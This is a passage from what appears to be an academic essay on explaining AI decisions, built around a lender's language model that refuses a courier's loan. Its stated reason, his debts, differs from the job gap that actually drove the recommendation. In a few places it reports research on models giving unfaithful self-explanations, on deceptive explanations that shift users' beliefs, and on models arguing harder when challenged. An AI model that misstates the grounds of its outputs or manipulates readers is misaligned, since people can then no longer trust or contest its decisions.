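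That last step doesn't follow. Doctors treated some infections successfully before anyone knew about bacteria, but bacteria were still relevant. The argument about content also leaves open which pattern produced a particular output. Suppose a model's history makes one pattern stand for unstable employment and another for high debt. The history alone can't show which of the two led the model to refuse the courier, but the engineer can find out by suppressing each in turn. She needs facts about the outside world to label the patterns correctly, but she already uses such facts when she checks whether a pattern is strong in the files of people who have been out of work.

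In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers can accept externalism by either including the environment in what they interpret or limiting themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. A narrow description would replace "water" with something like "the clear liquid around here", and Chalmers thinks this would lose little explanatory power. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats what determines the content of an internal pattern as an open question.

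Cappelen and Dever also acknowledge that their theory would do little for Lucie. It aims to show how the number 550 can mean that she is high risk, but it gives her no procedure for finding out why she is.

### The double-standard argument

Human officials give reasons without revealing what went on in their heads. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people accept this from judges and loan officers and should not demand more from machines.

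There is evidence that human decisions are opaque too. One researcher thinks that human credit checkers decide largely on how much they like the applicant in the first few seconds, which favours the well dressed. Judges who have settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, even though that view may rest on impressions the judge could not put into words. People are often wrong about their own motives and readily invent reasons afterwards.

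Zerilli and colleagues still see value in human reasons. They use Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance describes what a thing is made of, the design stance describes how its parts work together, and the intentional stance describes its beliefs and desires. For example, an intentional explanation of why Mary stays at home on Saturday is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her decision well, while a list of her brain states would be useless to anyone who wanted to understand it. They argue that official decisions have the same form as Mary's, though their content differs, so explanations of automated decisions should resemble the one about Mary.

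They recommend telling people how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They fear that stricter demands would keep accurate systems out of the fields that need them most. As an example, they cite a House of Lords committee, which in a 2018 report opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

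These recommended explanations are causal claims, not justifications. The statement about night driving identifies what would have changed the insurer's decision, and this can be established without looking inside the model. For the courier, an accurate statement of this type would name the job gap and leave out his debts, contradicting the paragraph the model wrote. The argument therefore supports explaining decisions without inspecting the model's internals, but not accepting whatever reasons a model gives.

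Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions. This illusion may explain why people hold machines to a higher standard, but it doesn't show whether the double standard is justified.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think there are good grounds for holding software to a higher standard of transparency than people. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the plane's stabilising software a false reading of its angle, and the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. That description omits the design's heavy reliance on a single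 sensor, which the engineers needed to know about. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, and that people can often examine software in ways that nobody can examine a brain. People also choose how software works and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for its decisions than for another person's.

Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. A network that recognises dogs in photographs might rely on a quantity such as

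x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x represents the colour of one pixel. Nobody knows how to translate this into a belief about dogs, so there may be no humanlike reason to report. A tool could offer an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to a quantity they did not understand.

The crash example shows that explanations in terms of reasons are not always preferable, and why the mechanism can matter to people who are not engineers. Someone chose to rely on one sensor, and the victims' families could not ask anyone to justify that choice until investigators had found it.

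The argument from proper black boxes is less persuasive for cases like the courier's, because debts and job gaps are individually meaningful in a way that pixels are not. The lender can change one of them and see whether the recommendation changes. If some quantity inside the model has no translation, describing the model's design will not give the courier a reason either. That would count against using the model on him, rather than in favour of giving him a longer technical account.

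Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the comparison with people on different grounds. Hill argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, what remains hidden in them is more dangerous. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, vary little from person to person and are fairly predictable, while AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A prejudiced loan officer will probably discriminate in ways that auditors have seen before, but a model's discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways.

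*Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that algorithms are harder to question than officials but easier to test. They apply the same procedure to thousands of cases, and a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 allows exact tests of what would have changed the result. The lender can run the courier's file again without the job gap, but the officer can't forget the gap once she has read about it. Such tests do not require anyone to disclose how the model works.

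Zerilli and colleagues answer the point about scale by noting that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people. They would therefore set the standard by what is at stake, not by who decides. That is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difference in what can be tested. They are right that people affected by a decision seldom need a description of the system's internals. But a lender that can easily check which factors mattered has less excuse for not knowing than a loan officer who can only consult her memory. They also concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

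### Asking for justifications instead

Some scholars would make justification the main requirement. The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri has argued under data protection law that an organisation should show that its automated decisions are justified, not just describe how the system reached them. According to *Record Sufficiency*, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer similarly think that explanations alone cannot make an algorithmic decision legitimate. In their view, the organisation must be able to justify the decision, and the people affected must be able to contest it.

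Henin and Le Métayer also designed a tool, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision using stated norms. Freiesleben and colleagues approve of the idea but consider the tool hard to use, because the organisation must first write out all its norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. The lender would have to decide in advance whether a spotless payment record outweighs a debt ratio four points over the limit, and whether it still does when the applicant has been out of work. The lender leaves exceptions to its loan officers because it has not settled such questions.

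Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* takes a more moderate position than its title suggests. It proposes a broad reading of the right to an explanation that would cover both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

### Justifying one output and justifying the system

A lender that uses a language model to read loan files needs to justify both refusing a courier a loan and using the model at all. Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò address the use of the system, proposing that organisations publish what a system is designed to achieve and the evidence that it achieves it. The lender might state that the model is there to reduce losses from unpaid loans, and then publish how often the borrowers it recommended defaulted.

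Zerilli and colleagues describe two kinds of audit for a system. Accreditation-based audits check for the right credentials, such as a certificate issued before purchase, while performance-based audits use regular independent reviews to check that the system does its work properly. Zerilli and colleagues think accreditation may be enough for a program that recommends web pages, but that parole decisions and medical screening need both kinds of audit.

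A good record for the system does not guarantee a good decision about each person. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a lender that approves an applicant only if

P(Y = 1 | x) > τ

where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, x is the information in the file and τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk the lender accepts. Suppose that 12 in every 100 borrowers over the debt limit default, compared with 6 in every 100 others, and that the lender sets τ at 0.90. Going by the debt limit alone, the chance of repayment is 0.88 for people over it and 0.94 for the rest, so the lender refuses everyone over it. For every 100 people it refuses, it avoids 12 defaults and turns away 88 people who would have repaid.

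If the courier is one of the 88, Freiesleben and colleagues would call the decision to refuse him epistemically correct, because it follows from the available information and the risk that the lender accepts. They would also call it normatively incorrect, because the lender aims to lend to people who will repay. He needs evidence about himself, such as his payment record, because better statistics about the debt limit would not help him.

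A defender of the system could reply that a fair procedure justifies its results even when some of them are mistaken, as a fair exam justifies failing a capable student who had a bad day. This has some force, but exam boards correct marking errors and hear appeals, and the lender's procedure is fair only if it does something similar. Conversely, an output may be easy to justify even when the use of the model is not, as when an untested model recommends refusing an applicant who has no income and large debts.

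### Sound reasons that made no difference

A justification can be sound even if it played no part in producing the output it supports. The debt ratio, for example, supports the recommendation to refuse the courier but played no part in producing it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey article whose definition of justification explicitly allows for this.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) accepts that the reasons a language model gives may not be the causes of its output, but still finds a use for them. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral understanding and asks how to judge them in roles with moral consequences, such as driving a public bus. Part of the answer is to check whether the reasons they give after a decision are intelligible and well grounded. On this view, justification is a performance that the public can assess, and it need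 not report any inner deliberation. Brophy also warns that people who mistake such reasons for the real causes will trust a model too much.

There is a good case for explaining the reasons that support an output, because they can justify it regardless of what caused it. If the 40 per cent limit is fair, the figure is correct and no exception applies, the lender should refuse the loan whatever made the model write "refuse", just as a valid proof is still valid if its author found it by luck.

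But the public does not always judge reasons carefully. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to push into a photocopier queue. Those who added "because I have to make copies" succeeded more often than those who gave no reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. A model could satisfy its audience with reasons no better than that. Brophy's standard therefore depends on someone examining the reasons properly.

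Even a careful examination of the courier's case would miss some faults. Suppose a colleague of his also spends 44 per cent of his income on debts but has never been out of work, and the model recommends approval. The limit supports refusing both of them, so it can't explain why only the courier was turned down. The lender is in effect applying a rule about job gaps that it has never stated or defended. Someone would have to compare the two files or test the model to discover this, because even sound reasons for refusing the courier wouldn't reveal it.

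The lender's justification also holds only if there was no case for an exception, and the policy leaves that judgement to an officer. The officer was leaning towards approval until she read the model's paragraph, which did not mention exceptions. The credit manager can argue afterwards that the courier did not deserve an exception, but can't claim that anyone decided that at the time.

The lender could fix this by asking another officer to decide the case without seeing the model's recommendation. If she considered an exception and still refused the loan because of the debt figure, the debts would be an operative reason for the new refusal, though still not for the model's recommendation. Until then, the credit manager can truthfully tell the courier that the refusal complies with the lender's policy. Saying that the lender refused him because of his debts is a causal claim, and it needs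 evidence that lower debts would have changed the result. Researchers use experiments to gather this kind of evidence about the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

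## The case for explaining what outputs do to people

The engineer's account of the recommendation and the credit manager's defence of it both leave out how the model's paragraph affected the loan officer. Some philosophers and designers think this effect most needs explaining. Language models write fluently, infer what their readers want and adapt to it, so they can change what people believe and choose without anyone noticing. For someone about to act on a model's answer, knowing how and why it may be swaying them is therefore more important than knowing how the model computed it.

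Petrocchi and colleagues argue for this view in detail. Their technical objection to existing explanation tools is that most suit programs that output a single label. A chatbot's answer is a whole text, with many choices of content and style. It depends on the earlier conversation and may combine the model's output with results from a search tool or a program that runs code. A map of influential words accounts for little of this.

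Their ethical complaint would apply even if the tools worked perfectly. Engineers use them to find faults, and companies use them to show that they comply with regulations. Neither purpose requires anyone to tell users why a system steers them in a particular direction.

### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Petrocchi and colleagues take their standard for acceptable influence from the philosopher Michael Klenk. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) defends the "indifference view", which holds that influence is manipulative when it is aimed at some goal, which rules out accidents, and its means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a politician might put a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred. The picture gives voters no reason to support the politician, and the politician did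 not choose it for that purpose.

Whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method, so a sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it fails. A manipulator may want to help, and the influence may be rational. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) counts it as manipulation when a politician uses good arguments only because she expects them to win votes.

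Software may have no intentions, so Klenk looks at its function instead. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos that will keep people watching, regardless of whether the videos give them any reason to watch. On the indifference view, this is manipulative whatever the designers intended.

Suppose the lender could have shown its officers a bare score but chose a written paragraph because officers overruled bare scores too often. The paragraph would then be manipulative, even though the 44 per cent figure is true and the limit is sound. The same paragraph would not be manipulative if the lender chose it so that officers could check the recommendation against the policy. Klenk tentatively suggests that the aim of revealing reasons need not be the only motive, but should be strong enough to affect the choice of method across a range of circumstances. Nobody could tell the lender's motive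 by reading the paragraph, so an auditor could ask which versions the lender tried, and whether it kept the one officers obeyed most often or the one that best enabled them to recognise an exception.

According to the main rival view, the "vulnerability view", manipulators exploit people's weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulators' own ends. The philosopher Hao Wang adapted it from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. An investigator who accepted it would look at the officer rather than the lender's motives, because the lender may have relied on her being too busy to argue.

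Klenk replies that exploiting a weakness is not enough for manipulation. A manager who openly threatens to ruin an employee's career exploits a weakness, but Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because they require the influence to be hidden. Klenk also rejects that requirement, because if victims could undo manipulation just by noticing it, the response might be to teach them to be more alert instead of disciplining the manipulators.

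Klenk acknowledges that the indifference view risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, adds that manipulation can be permissible, for instance when a company explains its algorithm for the wrong reasons but still informs people well. This makes the broad definition easier to accept, but it also means that a critic who has shown an output to be manipulative must still argue that it is wrong.

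The two views also help with different parts of an influence explanation. The lender's motives help explain why the officer saw a confident paragraph instead of a bare score, but to explain why the paragraph changed her mind, an investigator would need to know about her workload and the lender's rule on written justifications.

### How transparency can manipulate

Klenk and Wang agree that explaining an algorithm can itself be a way of manipulating people. Wang's example is the FICO score, which over 90 per cent of American lenders use to judge whether someone is a safe borrower. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into it and where the data come from. People learn, for example, that paying bills on time improves their score.

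Wang argues in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that disclosures like this set norms and justify them with a scientific story, so that people follow the norms less critically. Consumers come to see the scoring system as neutral and stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge interest to well-disciplined borrowers who are less likely to default.

Klenk accepts the conclusion but not the argument. People follow norms all the time, and Klenk sees no reason to call this habit a vulnerability. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone described it, and keeping quiet about it would hardly be better. This is a good reply to the claim that disclosure always exploits people. But Wang may still be right that people who have read about the FICO score are less likely to question it than people who haven't, which is an empirical question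 Klenk leaves open.

On the indifference view, whether a company manipulates people with an explanation depends on why it chose to explain itself that way. Suppose an organisation decides to be open about its algorithm because it thinks this is right, and can use either a text or a video. It manipulates users if it chooses the video to win their favour, but not if it chooses the same video because people learn more from videos. An explanation can also be accurate but useless. Klenk's example is telling people that an algorithm's output determines their credit rating, which gives someone who doesn't know what a credit rating is no reason to do or believe anything.

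Wang returned to the subject in *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), arguing that technology companies can use selective openness to soothe the public and avoid stricter regulation. Wang accepts that nobody can reflect on every detail of their life, and that many people do not mind how a credit score shapes their behaviour. But Wang argues that democracy depends on people being able to reflect when they want to, and that society as a whole therefore has a duty to protect that ability.

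Petrocchi and colleagues agree that transparency can be manipulative, and give the example of a system that offers explanations merely because a software library makes them easy to add. Yet they also write that a correct and helpful answer can be manipulative if it comes without an explanation that reveals reasons. This makes having an explanation sound more decisive than it is on Klenk's definition. A lender that attached explanations to every recommendation purely to keep its officers using the model would still be manipulating them. Conversely, an answer designed to show the reader the relevant reasons needs no separate explanation.

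### Explanations attached to each answer

Petrocchi and colleagues propose that every answer come with "explanatory metadata", which consists of four kinds of short notes. The last column of the table shows each kind applied to the loan case.

| Kind of note | What it covers | Example from Petrocchi and colleagues | Possible note to the loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | How the model interpreted the request | The answer draws on particular points in the user's question. | The recommendation draws on the applicant's debts and work history. |
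| Justificatory | The rationale or constraints behind the answer | A tutoring chatbot says it will help a student solve an algebra problem instead of giving the solution. | The policy sets a 40 per cent limit but allows exceptions. |
| Causal | What led to the answer | The answer emerged because of its similarity to the user's keywords. | The job gap moved the recommendation towards refusal. |
| Precautionary | How far to rely on the answer | Confidence is only 62 per cent, so the user should be cautious. | The model is less reliable for applicants who have never missed a payment. |

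The categories overlap, and Petrocchi and colleagues count the tutor's reply as both justificatory and precautionary. But the loan case shows why someone might want all four. The officer read a paragraph that omitted the job gap, the possibility of an exception and any doubt about the recommendation. With accurate notes on these points, she might have approved the loan. The courier would benefit only indirectly, because the notes would appear on her screen and not in his letter.

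Their procedure for producing the notes begins by running the model and keeping both its answer and a record of its internal state. The software then collects six types of data:

- a map of the most influential parts of the input;
- clusters of related material in the question and answer;
- a confidence score;
- the rules that were active;
- alternative answers;
- the user's profile.

Each kind of note has its own module, which turns these data into a short text. The software merges the texts and shows them to the user with the answer. It also logs the data for later inspection.

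Petrocchi and colleagues planned to test this with models including GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, but report no results. Users would rate their agreement with statements such as "I trust this explanation" on a seven-point scale. The researchers would separately test whether people make better decisions with the notes than with the answer alone. They would also check whether the length of the explanations and the number of modules used varied with users' expertise.

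Comparing decisions is the most informative of these tests. The trust rating measures plausibility, so a false but reassuring note could score higher than a true one. None of the planned measures would show whether the notes were faithful.

### Who writes the notes, and whether they give reasons

The model that swayed the officer would also write the notes about how it swayed her. Petrocchi and colleagues concede in a footnote that this raises ethical concerns about trust, and leave the problem to future work. The problem is serious because the model's paragraph already gave the debts as the reason for a recommendation that the job gap produced, and a causal note by the same model could repeat the mistake. Similarly, if the tutoring chatbot's owners had told it to withhold solutions so that students would subscribe for longer, it could still say that it wanted to help them learn.

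A misleading explanation can also add to the influence it is supposed to reveal. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Asking the model to defend itself may not help either. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants in which models responded to challenges by arguing harder.

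The lender could avoid part of the problem by not having the model write the notes. Ordinary software could rerun the courier's file through the model without the job gap and report whether the recommendation changed. The credit manager could write the justificatory note and include the exceptions. Someone would still have to decide which facts to show the officer, and the lender would have the same incentive to choose the ones that kept her compliant. Outside auditors could use the log to check for this if it recorded the right things.

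Much of what the proposed software would record is not a reason for anything. In one example, a chatbot reports 85 per cent confidence and says it gave the answer because no available alternative scored higher. This shows the user how the model selected the answer, but not what supports it. The figure could still be useful if someone had checked that about 85 of every 100 answers marked "85 per cent" turn out to be right, because the user would then have some reason to believe the next one. Without such a check, the number may only make the answer sound more careful.

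Attention maps are a weaker basis for a note. They show how much weight the model's attention step gave to each word, and Petrocchi and colleagues warn that such data do not always show how a model produced an output. They also criticise word-highlighting tools as partial and hard to read. Yet the first item their software collects is an attention map, and one of their sample notes for users includes the words "attention peaks on key terms". Even if the map were accurate, the officer would learn only which words had affected the recommendation, not whether they should have.

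The sample causal note has a different fault. It attributes an answer to its similarity to the user's keywords, but similarity between two texts does not show that one produced the other. The software would need to change the keywords and check whether the answer changed, and the procedure has no such step. The procedure also retrieves "activated rules" from the model's internal state, but a language model keeps no list of the instructions that affected an answer. The software could show the officer the lender's instructions to the model, but it would need further tests to determine which of them affected the answer.

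These faults do not undermine the case for telling people about influence, but the notes would need better evidence. Some of it would have to come from mechanistic work or from experiments on inputs, the kinds of research that Petrocchi and colleagues set out to go beyond.

### Looking at the system in use

Even a perfect set of notes would describe only the model and its answer. It would leave out the rule that made disagreeing with the model more trouble for the officer than agreeing with it. Inspecting every weight in the model would not reveal that rule, which the lender could change without altering the model.

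Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a general argument of this type in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). According to the summary in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), the argument is that the ideal of transparency is flawed because seeing a system is not the same as knowing it, the system may change while people examine it, and it has power over the people looking. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system, at the people and organisations that make it up and the relations between them, as well as inside it.

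They also doubt that disclosure alone brings about change. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) treats transparency as a precondition of public accountability, but it cites them for the point that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them. Even if the lender published the engineer's finding about job gaps, the courier would still need someone with the authority to make the lender reconsider.

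Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a case in which people gained that kind of leverage without any access to an algorithm. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave workers no way to share information about the clients who hired them. Researchers built a site called Turkopticon that showed how clients behaved, especially the ones who treated workers badly. Workers could then act together to get better jobs. Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful if it is technically possible, connects to people's lives and gives them some way to act.

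Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, go further and deny that explainability is a property of a model. They think people understand a system by doing things with it, much as they understand a hammer by using it. A system is explainable to the extent that it gives people reliable ways to predict what it will do, check it and correct mistakes.

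They illustrate this with an invented clinic where patients take numbered tickets. The screen calls number 7, then 9, then 31, 27 and 44. People start to argue, and some crowd round the desk. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" and lists factors such as stronger symptoms and higher risk, but the arguing continues. Then Mae, the senior clerk, announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be for emergencies, and that the clinic will then return to ticket order, starting with number 10. She points to a banner that will always show when an override is happening and which number comes next, and tells anyone who gets worse to come to the desk. People sit down and the queue resumes.

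Pafla and colleagues say that Mae succeeded without revealing anything about the assistant's internal state. She told people what was happening, what would happen next and what they could do about it. The assistant's reasons may have been accurate, but patients could not tell from them whether the numbers still meant anything.

The example shows that an accurate explanation can fail because its audience can't use it. It does not show that causes are unimportant, since Mae began with the bus accident, which caused the disruption. Pafla and colleagues consider the objection that the assistant only needed more information about the situation. They accept that the right information could help, but reply that it would do so only by making the assistant more of a participant in the clinic's work. Judging explanations by whether they restore order is also risky, because people would have sat down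 just the same if Mae had invented the accident to cover up favouritism.

They are also sceptical of research into models' internals. Researchers decide how to group features and what to call them, and may mistake their own categories for discoveries about the model. This is a fair warning about labels such as "Texas" or "unstable employment". It is a weaker objection to the experiments in which researchers changed a pattern and correctly predicted the new output, because a label alone could not have made the prediction come true.

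The strongest part of their proposal is the standard for evaluating explanations. They would test whether an explanation helps users question the system, coordinate with each other and correct errors, rather than ask whether users like it or find it plausible. The loan officer might do better with a screen that let her edit the file and rerun the model than with another paragraph of explanation, because she could find out for herself that the debts made no difference.

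### Disclosing influence and measuring it

Arguments for explaining influence tend to combine two claims that need different support. The first is that people who influence others should disclose their reasons. This is a moral claim, and it could be true even if most outputs had little effect on anyone. The second is that someone should measure what outputs do to people. The indifference view supports only the first claim, because it classifies influence by why someone chose the means, not by how it affected the recipient.

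Comparing officers who see the model's paragraph with similar officers who don't gives its effect as

E = P(refuse | paragraph) − P(refuse | no paragraph)

If 70 of 100 officers refuse the loan after reading the paragraph and 45 of 100 refuse it without reading the paragraph, E is 0.25. That would be strong evidence that the paragraph changes decisions, but it would not show whether the lender wrote its instructions to inform officers or to make them agree. Similarly, full and honest notes about the lender's aims would not show whether E was 0.25 or zero.

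Notes added to an answer also affect people's decisions, and not always as intended. A warning about exceptions might lower refusals to 50 in 100, or it might raise them to 80 if the extra text made the recommendation look more thorough. The experiment that Petrocchi and colleagues planned could detect whether notes change the quality of decisions, because it compares people who see an answer with people who see the same answer plus notes. But it could not show the effect of the answer itself, because everyone sees it. Measuring that would require a third group that decides without seeing any answer, which persuasion experiments normally include.

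## Whether the three accounts compete

The engineer, the credit manager and the observer each gave the courier a true account of why he was refused, and the accounts don't contradict each other. They may simply have been answering different questions. If so, the courier only has to say what he wants to know.

Many disputes about explanation end there. Nobody can find out whether the 40 per cent limit is fair by studying activations, or learn how the paragraph affected officers from the lender's default records. But the model's paragraph and the engineer gave different answers to the same question. The paragraph gave the debts as the reason for recommending refusal, while the engineer gave the job gap, and the engineer's experiments support only the job gap.

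### Levels and stances

Explanatory pluralism is the view that one thing can have several valid explanations. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, illustrate it with the cheetah, which can run at up to 120 kilometres an hour. A physiologist can explain its speed by its muscles and metabolism, an ecologist by the fast prey it hunts, and an evolutionary biologist by the series of species it descends from.

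The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a pluralist scheme for explaining systems that process information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the appropriate problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition, which explains why the total doesn't depend on the order in which items are entered. This explanation applies whether the register works with cogs or chips.

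Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Researchers know little about how these models work but a good deal about the problem they learned to solve, which was to predict text. A system trained this way should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explanation of the errors doesn't describe any step of the calculation, so an account of how GPT-4 counts would add to it rather than replace it.

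Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances allow for similar variety. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats Dennett's example of a traveller who sets the alarm clock in a motel and relies on it without thinking about how it works. The traveller needs to know only what the clock is for, while someone repairing it needs to know about its parts.

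Neither scheme exactly matches the three accounts of the loan. Marr's computational level concerns the task the whole system performs, and a system may be well suited to a task that nobody should have given it. The beliefs and desires used in the intentional stance can be bad reasons, as Othello's were. Neither scheme has a level or stance for how an output affects its readers. The schemes do show that several descriptions of one system can be true together.

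However, the three accounts can all be true only if they are consistent with each other. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power supply, and also because its owner set it. Suppose she set it for seven and a short circuit set it off at six. The clock's purpose is still to wake her at seven, but that purpose doesn't explain why it beeped at six. Whether the purpose explains the beeping on a given morning depends on how the clock worked that morning.

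### Fitting explanations to an audience

Nyrup and Robinson think explanations are meant to help an audience understand something. They define a good explanation as one that gives people information that enables them to draw the inferences they need for some purpose. Mo may understand his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not to repair it. How explainable a fridge or a language model is therefore depends on who the explanation is for and what they need it for.

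The relevant purpose is the one that matters to whoever is discussing the explanation, and the audience may not share it. A regulator could hold that the courier should be able to contest the refusal, even if the courier only wants to know where else to apply. Two people who disagree about whether the lender has explained the refusal may really disagree about what the courier should be able to do.

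An obvious objection is that almost anything could count as a good explanation. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the only aim of explaining this is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. If they believe in astrology, an explanation based on the positions of the stars might work very well. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a comforting story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They would rather argue about the ethics openly than build the answer into the definition of "explanation".

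Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shares the focus on understanding but refuses to call everything that produces understanding an explanation, because the word would then mean nothing. Páez would rather give up on strictly true explanations of opaque models and look for other aids to understanding, such as simplified models. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations but is useful because it gets the lines, stations and connections right.

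The paragraph about the courier's debts is wrong about what the recommendation depended on. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates explanations of refused requests partly by whether acting on them would work. The paragraph fails that test, because paying off the debts would not change the recommendation. So even someone who judges explanations entirely by their usefulness needs to know what caused the recommendation.

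### Reasons that made a difference

Mechanists can argue that a stated reason explains an output only if it helped cause that output. The credit manager's defence of the refusal does not establish that the stated reason did so. This argument is stronger than the claim that the mechanistic account is one of several useful ones.

An example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, which Páez discusses, makes the same point. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. Vandals do burn down houses, and he may have had good grounds for suspecting them, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down. Páez considers the example too simple to settle what machine learning requires. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. This is a fair reason to tolerate approximations, but not to accept the model's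 paragraph. Newton's physics gives nearly the right forces on the bridge, but the debts are not an approximation of the job gap.

Some mechanists conclude that an explanation has to come from inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, whose prophecies people can trust because of its track record but not on their merits. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's statements about its own output are not explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced that output.

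This conclusion goes further than the argument about operative reasons. A model might correctly cite the job gap only because its training text often mentions job gaps in connection with refused loans. The statement would then be true by luck, and nobody should rely on the model's next statement, but the gap would still be the operative reason. Finding out whether it was means establishing what made a difference to the recommendation, which may be possible from outside the model.

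### Changing the file and watching the recommendation

The lender can edit the courier's file and run it again to see whether the decision changes. Asking the model what would change its decision is no substitute. Pafla and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic where a clerk asks an AI assistant what would reverse its advice to fast-track a patient with suspected heart trouble. It replies that a normal blood test and a less worrying heart trace could. When she asks about changing the blood test alone, it replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. Both answers are plausible, but she still doesn't know what the assistant would do if the blood test result were different.

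One rerun is not enough either, because the software usually picks the words partly at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the simplest approach, running the changed prompt many times and estimating how probable each output is. If the model recommends approving the courier in 10 of every 100 runs on his original file, a single approval after an edit could easily be chance. The lender must also keep its instructions the same throughout. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its decision may alter the decision, so a test without the request for a written paragraph might be testing a different decision.

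Suppose the lender runs four versions of the file 100 times each and counts the recommendations to refuse.

| | Debts at 44 per cent of income | Debts at 30 per cent of income |
|---|---|---|
| With the job gap | 90 | 88 |
| Without the job gap | 20 | 5 |

Removing the gap from the original file prevents 70 refusals in 100, while lowering the debts prevents 2. This is good evidence, obtained without looking inside the model, that the gap led to the refusals for this file and the debts did not. The model does not ignore debts, though, since lowering them reduces refusals from 20 to 5 among files without a gap.

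The test does not show which feature of the gap mattered. Deleting those lines removes the information that the courier was out of work, but it also makes the file shorter and his employment history tidier. The lender could separate these possibilities with more edits, such as replacing the gap with four months of parental leave or deleting the same amount of text elsewhere. Each edit can rule out only possibilities that someone has thought of.

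Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Another applicant might have heavier debts and a two-year gap, either of which is enough for the model to recommend refusal. If the lender removes only the gap or lowers only the debts, the model still recommends refusal, so neither seems to matter. Changing both alters the recommendation, but the lender still can't tell whether both contributed to the original one or only one did. An engineer might find out by tracing which patterns led to the output in the original run.

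The last gap in the evidence is files that nobody has tried. Páez argues that people who tinker with inputs can form only weakly supported generalisations, and that properly working out what a model would do requires theoretical knowledge of how it works. This argument undervalues careful tinkering. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* accepts that many different procedures can produce the same outputs, but points out that unusual cases and patterns of error can help tell them apart. If a child adds 36 and 59 and gets 85, she has probably forgotten to carry the 1, so her error is good evidence of the method she was using. Knowing the mechanism is most valuable when the lender has no similar cases to learn from, provided the engineer has described it correctly.

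### How effects can explain their causes

Influence explanations face a different objection. The paragraph changed the officer's mind only after the model had written it. A later event can't cause an earlier one, so her reaction can't explain why the model wrote the paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly separate causal-mechanistic explanations from "telic" ones, which explain a thing by its purpose or function.

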